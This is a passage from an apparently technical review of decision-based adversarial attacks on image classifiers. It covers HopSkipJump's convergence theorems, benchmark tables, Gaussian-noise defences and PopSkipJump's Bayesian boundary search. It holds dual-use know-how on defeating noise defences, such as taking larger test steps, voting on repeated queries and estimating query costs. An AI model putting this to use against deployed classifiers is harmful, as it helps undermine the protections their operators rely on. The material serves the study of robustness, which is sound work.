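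The search threshold follows from the radius. A test point at distance δ from x_t is only about δ/√d nearer to or further from the boundary than x_t, because nearly all of its displacement is parallel to the boundary. If the search stopped further from the boundary than that, almost every test point would be adversarial and the labels would carry little information. The search must therefore stop within about δ/√d of the boundary, which is d^(−3/2) of the distance when δ = distance/d.

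For a CIFAR-10 image at a distance of 1 from the original, a test point differs from x_t by about 0.000006 per pixel value. An ordinary image file stores values in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so saving the test point as one would round nearly all of these differences away. The attack as published therefore needs a classifier that accepts unrounded values.

The batch grows with √t because later iterations need more accurate estimates. The step length is proportional to the current distance divided by √t. Chen and colleagues compared this rule with several others on CIFAR-10, and it did better than steps that shrank faster with t, steps proportional to distance alone, and steps of fixed length. Trying many step lengths and keeping the best was eventually about as fast but used extra queries early on.

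They also tested sampling radii from a hundredth to a hundred times the one they chose, and the chosen radius gave estimates closest to the true normal on average. However, the appendix that reports this test gives the chosen radius as ten times the value in the main text. Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.robustness.attackers.classification.hop_skip_jump* stops its ℓ2 search at 0.01/√d and, after the first iteration, uses a radius of 1% of the distance whatever the dimension. That radius is about 30 times the published formula on CIFAR-10 and 1,500 times on ImageNet. The difference may not matter much on a deterministic classifier, since Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that a far larger radius worked equally well if the search threshold grew with it. But the radius matters a great deal when labels are noisy, so two implementations of HopSkipJump may cope with noise quite differently.

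With the published settings, 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10 allow about five iterations, 5,000 allow about 16, and 20,000 allow a little over 40. Roughly nine in ten queries go to estimating the normal. For a fixed batch, this estimate gets worse as d grows. On ImageNet, 100 labels give a direction about 89 degrees from the true normal, and the batch would have to grow in proportion to d to keep the same accuracy. Chen and colleagues note that their settings make the number of queries grow only with the logarithm of d, but this describes the binary search.

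### What the theorems assume

Chen and colleagues prove that the attack converges in a simplified version where the attacker knows the exact boundary normal and returns exactly to the boundary after each step. The proof assumes that there are only two classes, and that the difference between their probabilities is a smooth function of the input whose gradient never gets close to zero on the boundary. If the length of step t is the current distance from the original input times t^(−q), for some q strictly between 1/2 and 1, the attack converges to a point where the line from the original input meets the boundary at a right angle. If r is the cosine of the angle between that line and the normal at step t, then 1 − r is at most a constant times t^(q−1).

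This bound shrinks fastest when q is close to 1/2, which helps explain why the real attack uses 1/√t. But q = 1/2 is just outside the range the theorem covers. The attack may also reach only a local minimum, with closer adversarial images elsewhere. Chen and colleagues suspect this happens in targeted attacks, which start from an arbitrary image of the target class.

Their second theorem is about the estimate of the normal. It assumes that x_t lies exactly on the boundary and that the gradient of S changes at a limited rate L nearby. The cosine of the angle between the expected estimate and the true normal is then at least

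1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²),

where ‖∇S‖ is the length of the gradient. As δ approaches zero, the cosine approaches 1, so the estimate is unbiased in direction in the limit. With δ equal to the distance divided by d, the dimension cancels out of the bound. The theorem describes the average over infinitely many batches, though, and is compatible with an error of 82 degrees in any one of them.

A third theorem shows that subtracting the average label reduces the variance when the labels are uneven enough. For a batch of 100, this means a split of very roughly 55 to 45 or more uneven.

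None of the theorems covers the full attack, with its estimated normals and imperfect search, and the convergence proof does not extend to the ℓ∞ version, which moves every pixel value by the same amount in the direction given by the sign of g. Many real networks also are not smooth in the sense the theorems require. In practice this does not seem to matter much. Chen and colleagues attacked a random forest that first turned each pixel black or white, which has no useful gradient. When the cut-off between black and white was 0.1, around 96% of the adversarial images were within an ℓ2 distance of 3 after 1,000 queries. However, all the theorems require φ to be a fixed function of the input, so they do not apply to a classifier whose answer to the same input can vary randomly.

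### Results on deterministic classifiers

Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with the Boundary Attack and with Opt, which searches for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest to the original image. They used 1,000 correctly classified test images for CIFAR-10 and 100 for ImageNet. The table gives their results on residual networks (ResNets), as the median ℓ2 distance from the original image after each number of queries.

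| Dataset and goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| | Opt | 2.07 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | Opt | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
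| | Opt | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

On CIFAR-10, a distance of 0.56 corresponds to a typical change of less than 3/255 per pixel value, which is hard to see. HopSkipJump reached this distance with 1,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack was still at 2.34 after 5,000. In both untargeted tests, HopSkipJump was closer to the original after 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack was after 20,000. HopSkipJump's advantage on CIFAR-10 fell from a factor of five at 1,000 queries to a factor of two at 20,000, because the Boundary Attack starts slowly and then partly catches up.

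The gap was wider for ℓ∞ distance. On CIFAR-10, about 70% of HopSkipJump's adversarial images were within 8/255 of the original after 1,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to match that. The comparison is partly unfair because Brendel and colleagues designed the Boundary Attack for ℓ2 distance only.

Chen and colleagues also report that HopSkipJump comes close to white-box attacks. On CIFAR-10, the targeted version needed 5,000 to 10,000 queries to match the average distance of 0.33 achieved by Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack. On ImageNet, the untargeted version needed 10,000 to 15,000 queries to match the white-box attack's distance of 0.96, but that attack was targeted, which is a harder task. The targeted version did not reach that distance within 25,000 queries.

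The ImageNet figures also depend heavily on the test setup. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports an average distance of 11.65 for HopSkipJump after 10,000 queries on 1,000 ImageNet images, well above Chen and colleagues' median of 2.30 after 5,000. Xu and colleagues used a different network and larger images, and a few images that need large perturbations can raise an average far above the median.

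These results are now mainly of historical interest because later attacks need fewer queries. In the same test by Xu and colleagues, the best attack not guided by a second network reached 3.66 after 10,000 queries. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) lists six more decision-based attacks from the two years around HopSkipJump's release and after it. HopSkipJump remains a standard point of comparison, most recently in *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026). GuidedRay's targeted ℓ∞ attack succeeded on 81.0% of CIFAR-10 images within 5,000 queries, against 51.8% for HopSkipJump.

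### Where the attack relies on a single answer

HopSkipJump uses labels in two ways. To estimate the normal, it averages at least 100 of them, so one wrong label has little effect. Even in the two-dimensional example, which uses only four labels, a wrong label for the direction (0.8, 0.6) would increase the estimate's error from 13 degrees to 39, and the estimate would still point into the adversarial region.

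The binary search has no such protection. On CIFAR-10 it makes 18 consecutive queries, and each answer permanently discards half of the remaining interval. Suppose the first midpoint is adversarial but the classifier returns the original label by mistake. The search then continues between the midpoint and x̃, where there may be no boundary, and ends next to the midpoint. The test points around it will all be adversarial, so the estimate of the normal carries no information. Holistic AI's code then uses the plain average of the random directions, which amounts to a random step.

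The opposite mistake leaves x_t on the non-adversarial side of the boundary. Halving the step may then never produce an adversarial point, because the steps shrink towards x_t. The loop in Holistic AI's code has no limit on the number of halvings, so it would continue until a test point happened to get a wrong label. Each test relies on one label, so a single mistake is enough to accept a bad step. The starting image also depends on one label.

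The Boundary Attack is no safer, because it keeps or discards each image based on one or two labels. Brendel and colleagues had nevertheless suggested that decision-based attacks might cope better with a model's randomness than other attacks. They pointed out that dropout easily disrupts attacks that estimate gradients from small differences in scores, whereas a label usually stays the same when the scores vary a little. Labels are stable in this way far from the boundary, but these attacks make most of their queries close to it, where a small change in the scores can change the label.

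Chen and colleagues ran into the problem when they attacked region-based classification on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. This defence classifies many random points around the input and returns the majority label. The attack became unstable because the binary search could not reliably locate the boundary where the labels varied. They raised the search threshold to 0.01, which cut the search from 15 queries to 7. With that change and 2,000 queries, 93% of attacks succeeded within an ℓ2 distance of 3. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, HopSkipJump did about as well as a white-box attack tailored to the defence.

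Region-based classification was a fairly easy test of HopSkipJump against randomness, because it takes a majority vote before returning a label, so its labels are almost deterministic except very close to the boundary. A classifier that returns a single noisy label can be wrong anywhere along the line of the binary search, and a coarser threshold does not correct a wrong label at the first midpoint.

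## How noise stops these attacks, and the defences built on it, 2021

Noise disrupts HopSkipJump at three points: the binary search for the boundary, the test of each new step, and the estimate of the boundary normal. Random label flips mainly disrupt the search, while Gaussian noise on the input mainly disrupts the estimate. In 2021, two groups of researchers proposed Gaussian input noise as a defence that needs little computation, and reported that barely visible noise stopped most of the query attacks they tried.

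### Wrong answers in the binary search

Suppose noise swaps "adversarial" and "not adversarial" with the same probability ν at every query. Chen and colleagues set the search threshold at d^(−3/2) of the line, where d is the number of pixels. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the threshold is 1/21,952 of the line and the search takes 15 queries. All 15 answers are right with probability (1 − ν)^15. At ν = 5% that is 46%, so 54% of searches contain at least one wrong answer.

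Querying the classifier three times at each midpoint and keeping the majority answer reduces the risk. At least two of the three answers are wrong with probability 3ν²(1 − ν) + ν³. At ν = 5% this is 0.7%, so about 10% of searches still contain an error. At ν = 10%, 35% of searches do. This fits the MNIST experiment by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, where three votes were nearly enough at 5% flips but not at 10%.

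A wrong answer makes the search discard the half of the interval that contains the boundary. Even if all later answers are correct, the search then ends next to the midpoint where the mistake happened. If the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, a mistake at the first query leaves the search an average of 1/4 of the line's length from the boundary. This average distance falls to 1/64 for a mistake at the fifth query and 1/2,048 for one at the tenth.

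Even 1/2,048 of the distance is too far from the boundary, because HopSkipJump's test points differ from the boundary point by only about 1/22,000 of the distance in the direction that matters. Nearly all of them would therefore be on the same side of the boundary. Only mistakes in the last four queries or so do little harm, and at ν = 5%, the chance of a mistake in the first 11 queries is 43%.

Noise disrupts an untargeted attack on a ten-class classifier somewhat less than these figures suggest. When noise replaces a wrong label with a random other one, the new label is usually wrong too, so the attacker still correctly treats the input as adversarial. If half the midpoints are on each side of the boundary, about 35% of searches contain an error at ν = 5%, instead of 54%.

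The attack also finishes with a binary search, so a run that has gone perfectly until then can still return an image that is too far from the original or not adversarial.

### Accepting or rejecting a step by luck

The attacker tests each new step with a single query. If the answer is wrong at an adversarial point, the attacker only shortens a good step. A wrong answer at a non-adversarial point is worse, because the attacker accepts the point and starts the next binary search with both ends on the same side of the boundary. If the later answers are correct, that search ends at the accepted point, however far away the boundary is.

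If the previous search ended on the non-adversarial side, the attacker may have to keep halving the step until a wrong label ends the loop. At a flip rate of 5%, this takes 20 queries on average. By then, 19 halvings have reduced the step to about 1/500,000 of its original length, so the attacker has hardly moved.

### Labels that carry almost no information

Label flips only slightly worsen the estimate of the normal. A symmetric flip rate of 5% shrinks the average's component along the true normal by 10%. On CIFAR-10, this increases the angle between the estimate and the true normal from about 82 to about 83 degrees.

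Gaussian input noise has almost the opposite effect. Far from the boundary it rarely changes a label, so the first few queries of the binary search are reliable. If the boundary is straight, a point at distance m on the adversarial side gets an adversarial label with probability Φ(m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.01, that is 99.9% at a distance of 0.03 and 54% at 0.001. The search therefore ends within about 0.03 of the boundary, which would be enough if the attacker only needed a rough location.

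HopSkipJump's test points are much closer to the boundary than that. The table shows how often a typical test point on the adversarial side would get an adversarial label. It assumes that the boundary is straight, that the attack's boundary point lies exactly on it, and that this point is at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from the original on CIFAR-10 or 5 on ImageNet. The 1% radius is the one in Holistic AI's code.

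| Dataset | Sampling radius | σ = 0.001 | σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Published (distance / d) | 50.2% | 50.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% of the distance | 57% | 50.7% |
| ImageNet | Published (distance / d) | 50.003% | 50.0003% |
| ImageNet | 1% of the distance | 55% | 50.5% |

Without noise, every entry would be 100%. With the published radius, the answers the attacker averages are nearly as random as coin tosses, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the attacker would need prohibitively many queries.

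A useless estimate can also move the image further from the original, because a random step is almost at right angles both to the boundary's normal and to the line back to the original. The first step is as long as the current distance from the original, so it leaves the image about 1.4 times as far away but not noticeably deeper in the adversarial region. The next search may then end further from the original than the last one did.

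### Small Noise Defense

Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, proposed adding a little Gaussian noise to every image before classifying it. Their Small Noise Defense takes one line of code and works with any trained network. They mainly tested σ = 0.001 and σ = 0.01. The larger setting shifts a typical pixel value by about 2.5/255. Randomised smoothing normally uses noise at least 25 times as strong as this larger setting.

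Byun and colleagues knew that such weak noise does not stop white-box attacks. They reasoned that ordinary users submit images far from the boundary, where a little noise rarely changes the label, while query attacks depend on comparing almost identical images. Their measurements on CIFAR-10 support this. Noise with σ = 0.01 changed the label for 2.1% of clean images and 25% of decision-based attack queries. With σ = 0.001, the figures were 0.2% and 22%.

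At σ = 0.01, the noise reduced clean accuracy only slightly, from 91.3% to 90.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.1% to 75.5% on ImageNet. At σ = 0.001, accuracy fell by at most 0.03 percentage points. Raising the noise to σ = 0.02 lowered it by 3.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on ImageNet, so a defender cannot add much more noise without retraining the network.

They then attacked 1,000 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images and 250 from ImageNet. An attack succeeded if it found an adversarial image within an ℓ2 distance of 1 on CIFAR-10 or 5 on ImageNet. Besides HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack, they used Sign-OPT, which searches for the direction in which the boundary is nearest, and GeoDA, which assumes the boundary is almost flat and estimates its normal. The table gives the success rates.

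| Dataset and budget | Attack | No defence | σ = 0.001 | σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 queries | Boundary Attack | 84.6% | 61.3% | 20.0% |
| | Sign-OPT | 91.2% | 23.4% | 22.8% |
| | HopSkipJump | 89.2% | 81.9% | 22.7% |
| | GeoDA | 76.5% | 12.2% | 12.4% |
| ImageNet, 20,000 queries | Sign-OPT | 88.0% | 8.0% | 7.2% |
| | HopSkipJump | 99.6% | 32.4% | 8.4% |
| | GeoDA | 72.0% | 9.2% | 7.6% |

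By this measure, the defence did better than adversarial training. HopSkipJump succeeded on 36.0% of ImageNet images against an adversarially trained network, whose clean accuracy was only 57.9%.

The weaker noise slowed HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10 but did not stop it. The attack's success rate rose from 48.1% after 2,000 queries to 81.9% after 10,000. On the undefended network, it was 86.4% after 2,000. Byun and colleagues used the version of the attack in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library, mostly with default settings. If that version uses a radius of about 1% of the distance, the 57% in the earlier table would explain why the attack still worked. With the published radius, the attack would probably have done much worse.

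Some of the successes that remain at σ = 0.01 may be due mainly to the noise rather than the attack. GeoDA's success rate rose only from 12.0% to 12.4% between 2,000 and 10,000 queries, and doubling the noise to σ = 0.02 raised HopSkipJump's success rate from 22.7% to 30.1%. More noise should not help an attacker find the boundary, so it is more likely that the noise itself produced wrong labels for images close to the original, and these counted as successes.

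Byun and colleagues also write that randomised defences make the average distance from the original image grow as decision-based attacks continue. On ImageNet, it grew only for Sign-OPT, from 41 after 5,000 queries to 88 after 20,000. HopSkipJump still made some progress, with its average distance falling from 31 to 23, but this remained far above the limit of 5.

The defence cannot hide information that the attacker gets elsewhere. A hybrid attack that also used gradients from the attacker's own networks succeeded on 61.2% of ImageNet images despite noise of σ = 0.01. Combining the noise with adversarial training lowered the success rate to 42.4%, or to 16.4% excluding images that the network misclassified before any attack.

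### Repeating each query

Byun and colleagues also tested an attacker who takes a majority vote at each point. They ran HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.01 with up to 20 votes per point. Arranged by total number of queries, their success rates are:

| Total queries | No repeats | 5 votes | 10 votes | 20 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22.7% | 18.2% | – | – |
| 50,000 | 29.0% | 29.3% | 27.3% | – |
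| 100,000 | 30.1% | – | 34.9% | 34.0% |
| 200,000 | 31.0% | – | – | 46.6% |

They concluded that voting has limited value because it gives a lower success rate for the same number of queries. That was true at 10,000 queries, but voting made little difference at 50,000 and was clearly better at 200,000. By then, the attack without repeats had almost stopped improving, while the attack with 20 votes had gained more than 12 percentage points since 100,000 queries. The experiment ended before that improvement stopped.

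At the Google Cloud prices and limits mentioned earlier, 200,000 queries would cost about $300 and take just under two hours, and the attack would succeed less than half the time. That is a substantial obstacle for someone who wants to alter thousands of images, but perhaps not for someone who wants to alter only one. Giving every point the same number of votes is also wasteful, since some need far fewer.

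Voting did not help every attack. With ten votes and ten times the budget, the Boundary Attack improved from 20.0% to 32.9%, but Sign-OPT and GeoDA stayed at about 22% and 12%.

Byun and colleagues offer a second reason why voting should fail. A neural network is not linear, so its average output under noise can differ from its output without noise. In one of their examples, the output is the sum of the squared pixel values. For an all-zero ImageNet image and σ = 0.01, the output is 0 without noise but averages about 15 with it. However, noise raises the average by the same 15 for every image, so it does not mislead an attacker who compares two images. It could still move a boundary that depends on a fixed output value.

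The other example is a network unit that outputs the larger of 0 and its input. When the unit's weight is 1, its average output under noise is too high by at most 0.4σ, or 0.004 at σ = 0.01. Both examples prove that averaging can change the answer, but not that it moves a real network's boundary far enough to protect the network.

As evidence for real networks, Byun and colleagues cite the label-change rate, which is how often noise changes the label of an image that the attack submits. The rate was 18.9% without votes, 32.1% with five votes, 37.6% with ten and 41.0% with 20. They take this as support for their argument because the rate did not fall. But they define the rate as a comparison between a single noisy label and the label the network gives without noise, so it does not measure how often the majority label is wrong.

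The rate would also rise if voting brought the attack closer to the boundary. For a straight boundary and σ = 0.01, a label-change rate of 18.9% corresponds to a distance of about 0.009, and 41.0% to about 0.002. Two other measurements fit this explanation. HopSkipJump's rate was higher under the weaker noise, at 25.5%, where the attack mostly succeeded. The rate was only 12.0% in the long runs without votes, where the attack stalled.

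So the rising rates are probably a sign that voting was working, although an average over all queries is not conclusive. Comparing the majority label with the noise-free label at the same points would have been a more direct test.

### Random Noise Defense and the noise ratio

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Theoretical Study of Random Noise Defense against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, studied essentially the same defence. They asked how much noise a defender needs, and found that the answer depends on the attacker. Most of their analysis concerns score-based attacks, which estimate a gradient by comparing the scores of two nearby images. With attacker's noise of size μ and defender's noise of size σ, the estimate from one comparison is

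g = ((f(x + μu + σv₁) − f(x + σv₂)) / μ) × u,

where f is the score that the attacker wants to lower, u is the attacker's random direction, and v₁ and v₂ are two separate draws of the defender's noise. (Qin and colleagues write ν for the defender's noise, a letter that stands for the flip rate here.)

Suppose the score changes by 1 per unit of distance in its steepest direction. The attacker's test step typically changes the score by about μ, while the two noise draws change the comparison by about 1.4σ. With σ = 0.02 and μ = 0.001, the noise is 28 times as large as the change the attacker is trying to measure. The ratio σ/μ therefore matters more than σ alone.

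The same reasoning applies roughly to HopSkipJump, whose test points differ from the boundary point by about δ/√d per pixel value. On CIFAR-10, with a distance of 1 and σ = 0.01, the noise ratio is about 1,700 for the published radius and 55 for the 1% radius.

Qin and colleagues prove three theorems about how quickly a score-based attack converges. The first assumes that f is convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl, and that its slope is limited. The attacker then needs a number of queries of order

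(1 + r + r²) × d²/ε²

to get within ε of the lowest score, where r is the noise ratio. The first factor is 1.1 for a ratio of 0.1, 3 for a ratio of 1, and 111 for a ratio of 10. The second theorem drops the assumption of convexity and again finds that the number grows with r², though it guarantees only that the attack reaches a point where the averaged score is nearly flat.

Qin and colleagues infer that a higher ratio gives better protection. This is plausible, but the theorems do not prove it, because they give only upper bounds, which are numbers of queries that are always enough. A defender needs to know the minimum number of queries an attacker needs. If the upper bound rises from 10,000 to a million, some attack might still succeed with 10,000.

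The third theorem covers an attacker who repeats each query M times and averages the scores. The bound falls as M grows but stays above its noise-free value, and Qin and colleagues conclude that repetition has only a limited effect. The terms that keep the bound above that value seem to come from the proof rather than from the defence. With unlimited repeats, the attacker would know the average score under noise exactly. That average is a fixed function of the image, is still convex, and is no steeper than the original score, so the noise-free guarantee applies to it directly. Repeats cannot remove any difference between the average and the original score, but that difference matters only if the noise has moved the boundary.

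### Larger test steps

An attacker can lower the noise ratio without extra queries by taking larger test steps. Byun and colleagues considered this but set it aside, arguing that larger steps make the gradient estimate less accurate anyway.

In *Supplementary Materials of Random Noise Defense against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), the larger steps worked well for NES, a standard score-based attack. The table gives NES's success rates within 10,000 queries, using ℓ∞ distance.

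| Dataset | Defender's noise σ | μ = 0.0001 | μ = 0.001 | μ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | 0.01 | 37.9% | 56.3% | 100% |
| | 0.02 | 31.2% | 51.6% | 94.0% |
| ImageNet | 0 | 86.1% | 88.3% | 95.0% |
| | 0.01 | 13.0% | 28.9% | 82.1% |
| | 0.02 | 10.7% | 23.8% | 68.7% |

On CIFAR-10, noise of σ = 0.01 looks like a strong defence against an attacker who uses the smallest steps, but no defence against one who uses the largest. The larger steps did not reduce success on the undefended networks. But even with larger steps, some attacks still often failed against the noise. Bandit, another score-based method, succeeded on only 42% of CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.01 and μ = 0.01.

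Repeating queries helped less than taking larger steps. At σ = 0.02 and μ = 0.001, NES succeeded on 51.6% of CIFAR-10 images without repeats and on 67.3% with 20 repeats and 20 times the query budget. Making the steps ten times larger raised the success rate to 94.0% without increasing the budget. With the budget fixed at 10,000 queries, ten repeats raised the success rate of Square, an attack that changes square patches of the image, from 66.7% to 87.9% on CIFAR-10, but lowered that of NES on ImageNet from 23.8% to 21.9%.

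Qin and colleagues then let the attacker choose the best step size and number of repeats. Against noise of σ = 0.02, NES now succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, although the noise had lowered clean accuracy by four percentage points. They proposed training the network on noisy images, so that the defender could add more noise without losing much more accuracy. With σ = 0.05, this version reduced NES's success rate to 59.5% and kept clean accuracy at 90.3%, compared with 94.9% for the undefended network.

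*Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks* describes Random Noise Defense as widely benchmarked but of limited robustness, and proposes a replacement.

### Noise against attackers who see only labels

Qin and colleagues also report tests with decision-based attacks in their supplement, again using ℓ∞ distance. Sign Flip and RayS search for a good direction by trial and error, while HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT estimate a gradient or normal from small displacements. The table gives success rates, and those for Sign-OPT are at its smallest test step.

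| Dataset | Attack | No noise | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump | 99.8% | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| | Sign-OPT | 97.2% | 7.1% | 6.5% |
| | Sign Flip | 100% | 64.0% | 46.0% |
| | RayS | 100% | 94.0% | 79.0% |
| ImageNet | HopSkipJump | 85.0% | 20.9% | 12.1% |
| | Sign-OPT | 82.6% | 8.8% | 2.4% |
| | Sign Flip | 89.5% | 24.4% | 13.6% |
| | RayS | 93.3% | 71.6% | 67.4% |

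RayS withstood the noise far better than the other attacks, and on ImageNet its successful attacks at σ = 0.02 needed 787 queries on average. An attack that sees only labels is therefore not necessarily vulnerable to noise. Attacks that rely on tiny displacements seem to be affected most, as expected from the noise ratio. When the noise was raised to σ = 0.05, on a network fine-tuned to tolerate it, RayS's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 43.6% and HopSkipJump's fell to 4.8%.

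Qin and colleagues see these results as confirming their theory, but the evidence from Sign-OPT is weak. Increasing its test step from 0.01 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.01, raised its success rate only from 7.1% to 13.0%. The larger step gives a noise ratio of 0.1, which should have made the defence almost useless. One possible reason is that Sign-OPT applies its test step to a search direction rather than to pixel values, so the step and σ are not on the same scale. Sign-OPT also uses binary searches, which the theorems do not cover.

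The supplement reports no tests of decision-based attacks with repeated queries. Qin and colleagues also left HopSkipJump's sampling radius unchanged because the attack sets it by a fixed rule. Byun and colleagues tested voting but kept the library's default radius. HopSkipJump's poor results against both defences therefore come from tests that did not adjust the sampling radius, the change that helped NES most.

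## PopSkipJump: finding the boundary when answers are noisy, 2021

HopSkipJump's binary search fails under noise because each answer permanently rules out half of the remaining interval. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues replaced it with a search that updates the probability of each possible boundary position after every answer, so later answers can correct for a wrong one. The search also measures how noisy the classifier is near the boundary, which PopSkipJump uses to decide how many queries to use when estimating the boundary normal.

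### A curve with three parameters

Let position 0 on the search line be the adversarial image x̃ and position 1 the original image x*. On a deterministic classifier, the probability of the true class jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary. For a probabilistic classifier, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues assume that it rises along an S-shaped curve:

p(x) = ε + (1 − 2ε) × sigmoid(s(x − z)), where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−4t)).

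Here z is the position of the boundary, where p is one half. The noise floor ε is the chance of a wrong answer even far from the boundary. The slope s sets how sharply p rises. When ε = 0, p climbs from 12% to 88% over a distance of 1/s. If s is infinite, p is a step function, and if ε is also zero, the classifier is deterministic.

Softmax sampling fits this model well. With two classes, the softmax is a sigmoid of the difference between the logits, so the model is exact if that difference changes at a constant rate along the line. If the difference goes from −20 to +20, s is 10 at temperature 1 and 100 at temperature 0.1. Gaussian input noise and a straight boundary give a cumulative normal curve, which differs from a sigmoid with the same central slope by less than two percentage points.

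Label flips fit the model less well, because it assumes the same noise floor on both sides of the boundary. With ten classes and a flip rate of 5%, the true class has a probability of 95% on its own side but only 0.6% on the other, since a wrong label usually flips to another wrong label. This mismatch probably does little harm, because the step between the two levels is still in the right place.

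The model also puts the boundary where the true class has a probability of one half. This matches the majority-vote boundary only if just one other class has a significant probability. If the true class has a probability of 40% and two other classes have 30% each, the true class is still the most likely label, but the search treats the point as adversarial.

To check the shape, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues plotted the networks' probabilities along the search line at several stages of an attack, for one MNIST image and one CIFAR-10 image. Both sets of curves were sigmoids, with the CIFAR-10 ones closer to a step, and almost all the other images they tried gave similar curves. The plots show the networks' own output probabilities, so they are direct evidence only for softmax sampling, not for dropout or random cropping.

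Perception researchers fit the same kind of curve to people's answers, for example to the chance that someone notices a faint light. *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses* traces these methods back to QUEST, which estimates only the threshold (equivalent to z), and to the Ψ method, which uses Bayesian inference to estimate the slope as well. A lapse, meaning a wrong answer to an obvious stimulus, corresponds to the noise floor.

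### How the search works

The attacker knows none of the three parameters at the start, and treats every combination on a grid as equally likely. The grid has 101 positions for z on MNIST and 301 on CIFAR-10, 31 slopes between 10 and 1,000, and two noise floors. (The paper lists the two values of ε as 0.9 and 1. If position is measured from the original image, as in the paper's pseudocode, these correspond to noise floors of 10% and zero.) The search then repeats four steps:

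1. For each position on the line, compute how much information a query there would be expected to give about z, s and ε.
2. Query the classifier at the position with the highest value.
3. Multiply the probability of each combination by the chance it gave to the label that came back, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. This is Bayes' rule.
4. After every ten queries, check whether to stop.

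The expected information in the first step is called mutual information. It is the uncertainty about the label before the query, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the attacker already knew the three parameters. The subtraction removes the uncertainty that comes from the classifier's own randomness. An unpredictable label can help the attacker work out which side of the boundary a point is on, but it carries no information if every plausible combination of the parameters gives a probability of one half.

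*Bayesian Adaptive Estimation with Theoretical Bound* uses the same rule to choose stimuli for human subjects. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tried choosing the query that would most reduce the expected number of queries needed to estimate the normal, but mutual information worked better.

The stopping rule compares the number of queries used in the search with the number of later queries they save. The attacker uses a formula to calculate, from the current probabilities, how many queries it needs to estimate the normal. It ends the search if this number differs by no more than ten from the number calculated ten queries earlier. Suppose the number is 900 after 20 search queries, 640 after 30 and 634 after 40. The ten queries from 20 to 30 saved 260 later ones, so they were worth making, but the next ten saved only six, so the search ends.

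At high noise, a single estimate of the normal can take tens of thousands of queries, so even a 0.1% improvement justifies ten more search queries. The rule can also stop too early, because two successive numbers may happen to agree while the boundary's position is still uncertain.

When the search ends, the attacker averages each parameter, weighted by the probabilities, and uses the average z as the boundary point. About half the answers at that point are still the original label. To get a wrong label 90% of the time, the attacker has to move 0.55/s farther from the original, which is 5.5% of the line when s is 10. If the noise floor is above 10%, no point on the line gives a wrong label that often.

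### Five queries on a small grid

Suppose the boundary can be at only four positions, 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 or 7/8, and the curve is a perfect step. The noise floor is either zero or 10%, with equal probability. The true position is 3/8, the true noise floor is 10%, and the first answer is wrong. At each stage, the attacker queries the most informative of the points 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4.

| Query | Point | Label returned | z = 1/8 | z = 3/8 | z = 5/8 | z = 7/8 | Noise floor is 10% |
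|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 1/2 | Other (wrong) | 2.5% | 2.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 50% |
| 2 | 3/4 | Original | 4.3% | 4.3% | 87.0% | 4.3% | 52% |
| 3 | 1/2 | Original | 32.1% | 32.1% | 32.1% | 3.6% | 100% |
| 4 | 1/2 | Original | 47.1% | 47.1% | 5.2% | 0.6% | 100% |
| 5 | 1/4 | Other | 9% | 81% | 9% | 1% | 100% |

The first answer suggests that the boundary lies beyond the midpoint. Without noise, that would rule out the two lower positions. With a 10% noise floor, it makes them only nine times less likely than the upper ones, so each keeps a probability of 2.5%.

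An ordinary binary search would stop after two queries and settle on 5/8, with no way to correct the error. The Bayesian search gives 5/8 a probability of 87% at this stage, but it queries the midpoint again because the expected information there is 0.29 bits, against 0.18 at either of the other points. This time the classifier returns the original label. Two different labels at the same point are impossible without noise, so the search rules out a noise floor of zero, and the probability of 5/8 falls to 32%. Two more answers raise the probability of the correct position to 81%, and the weighted average is 0.38, close to the true value of 0.375.

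The actual search does this with 6,262 combinations on MNIST and 18,662 on CIFAR-10. Both grids have only one noise floor above zero, so label flips at 5% and at 10% look almost the same to the attacker. That may be why PopSkipJump used nearly the same number of queries at the two rates on MNIST, 17,856 and 17,931.

### How many queries a noisy search needs

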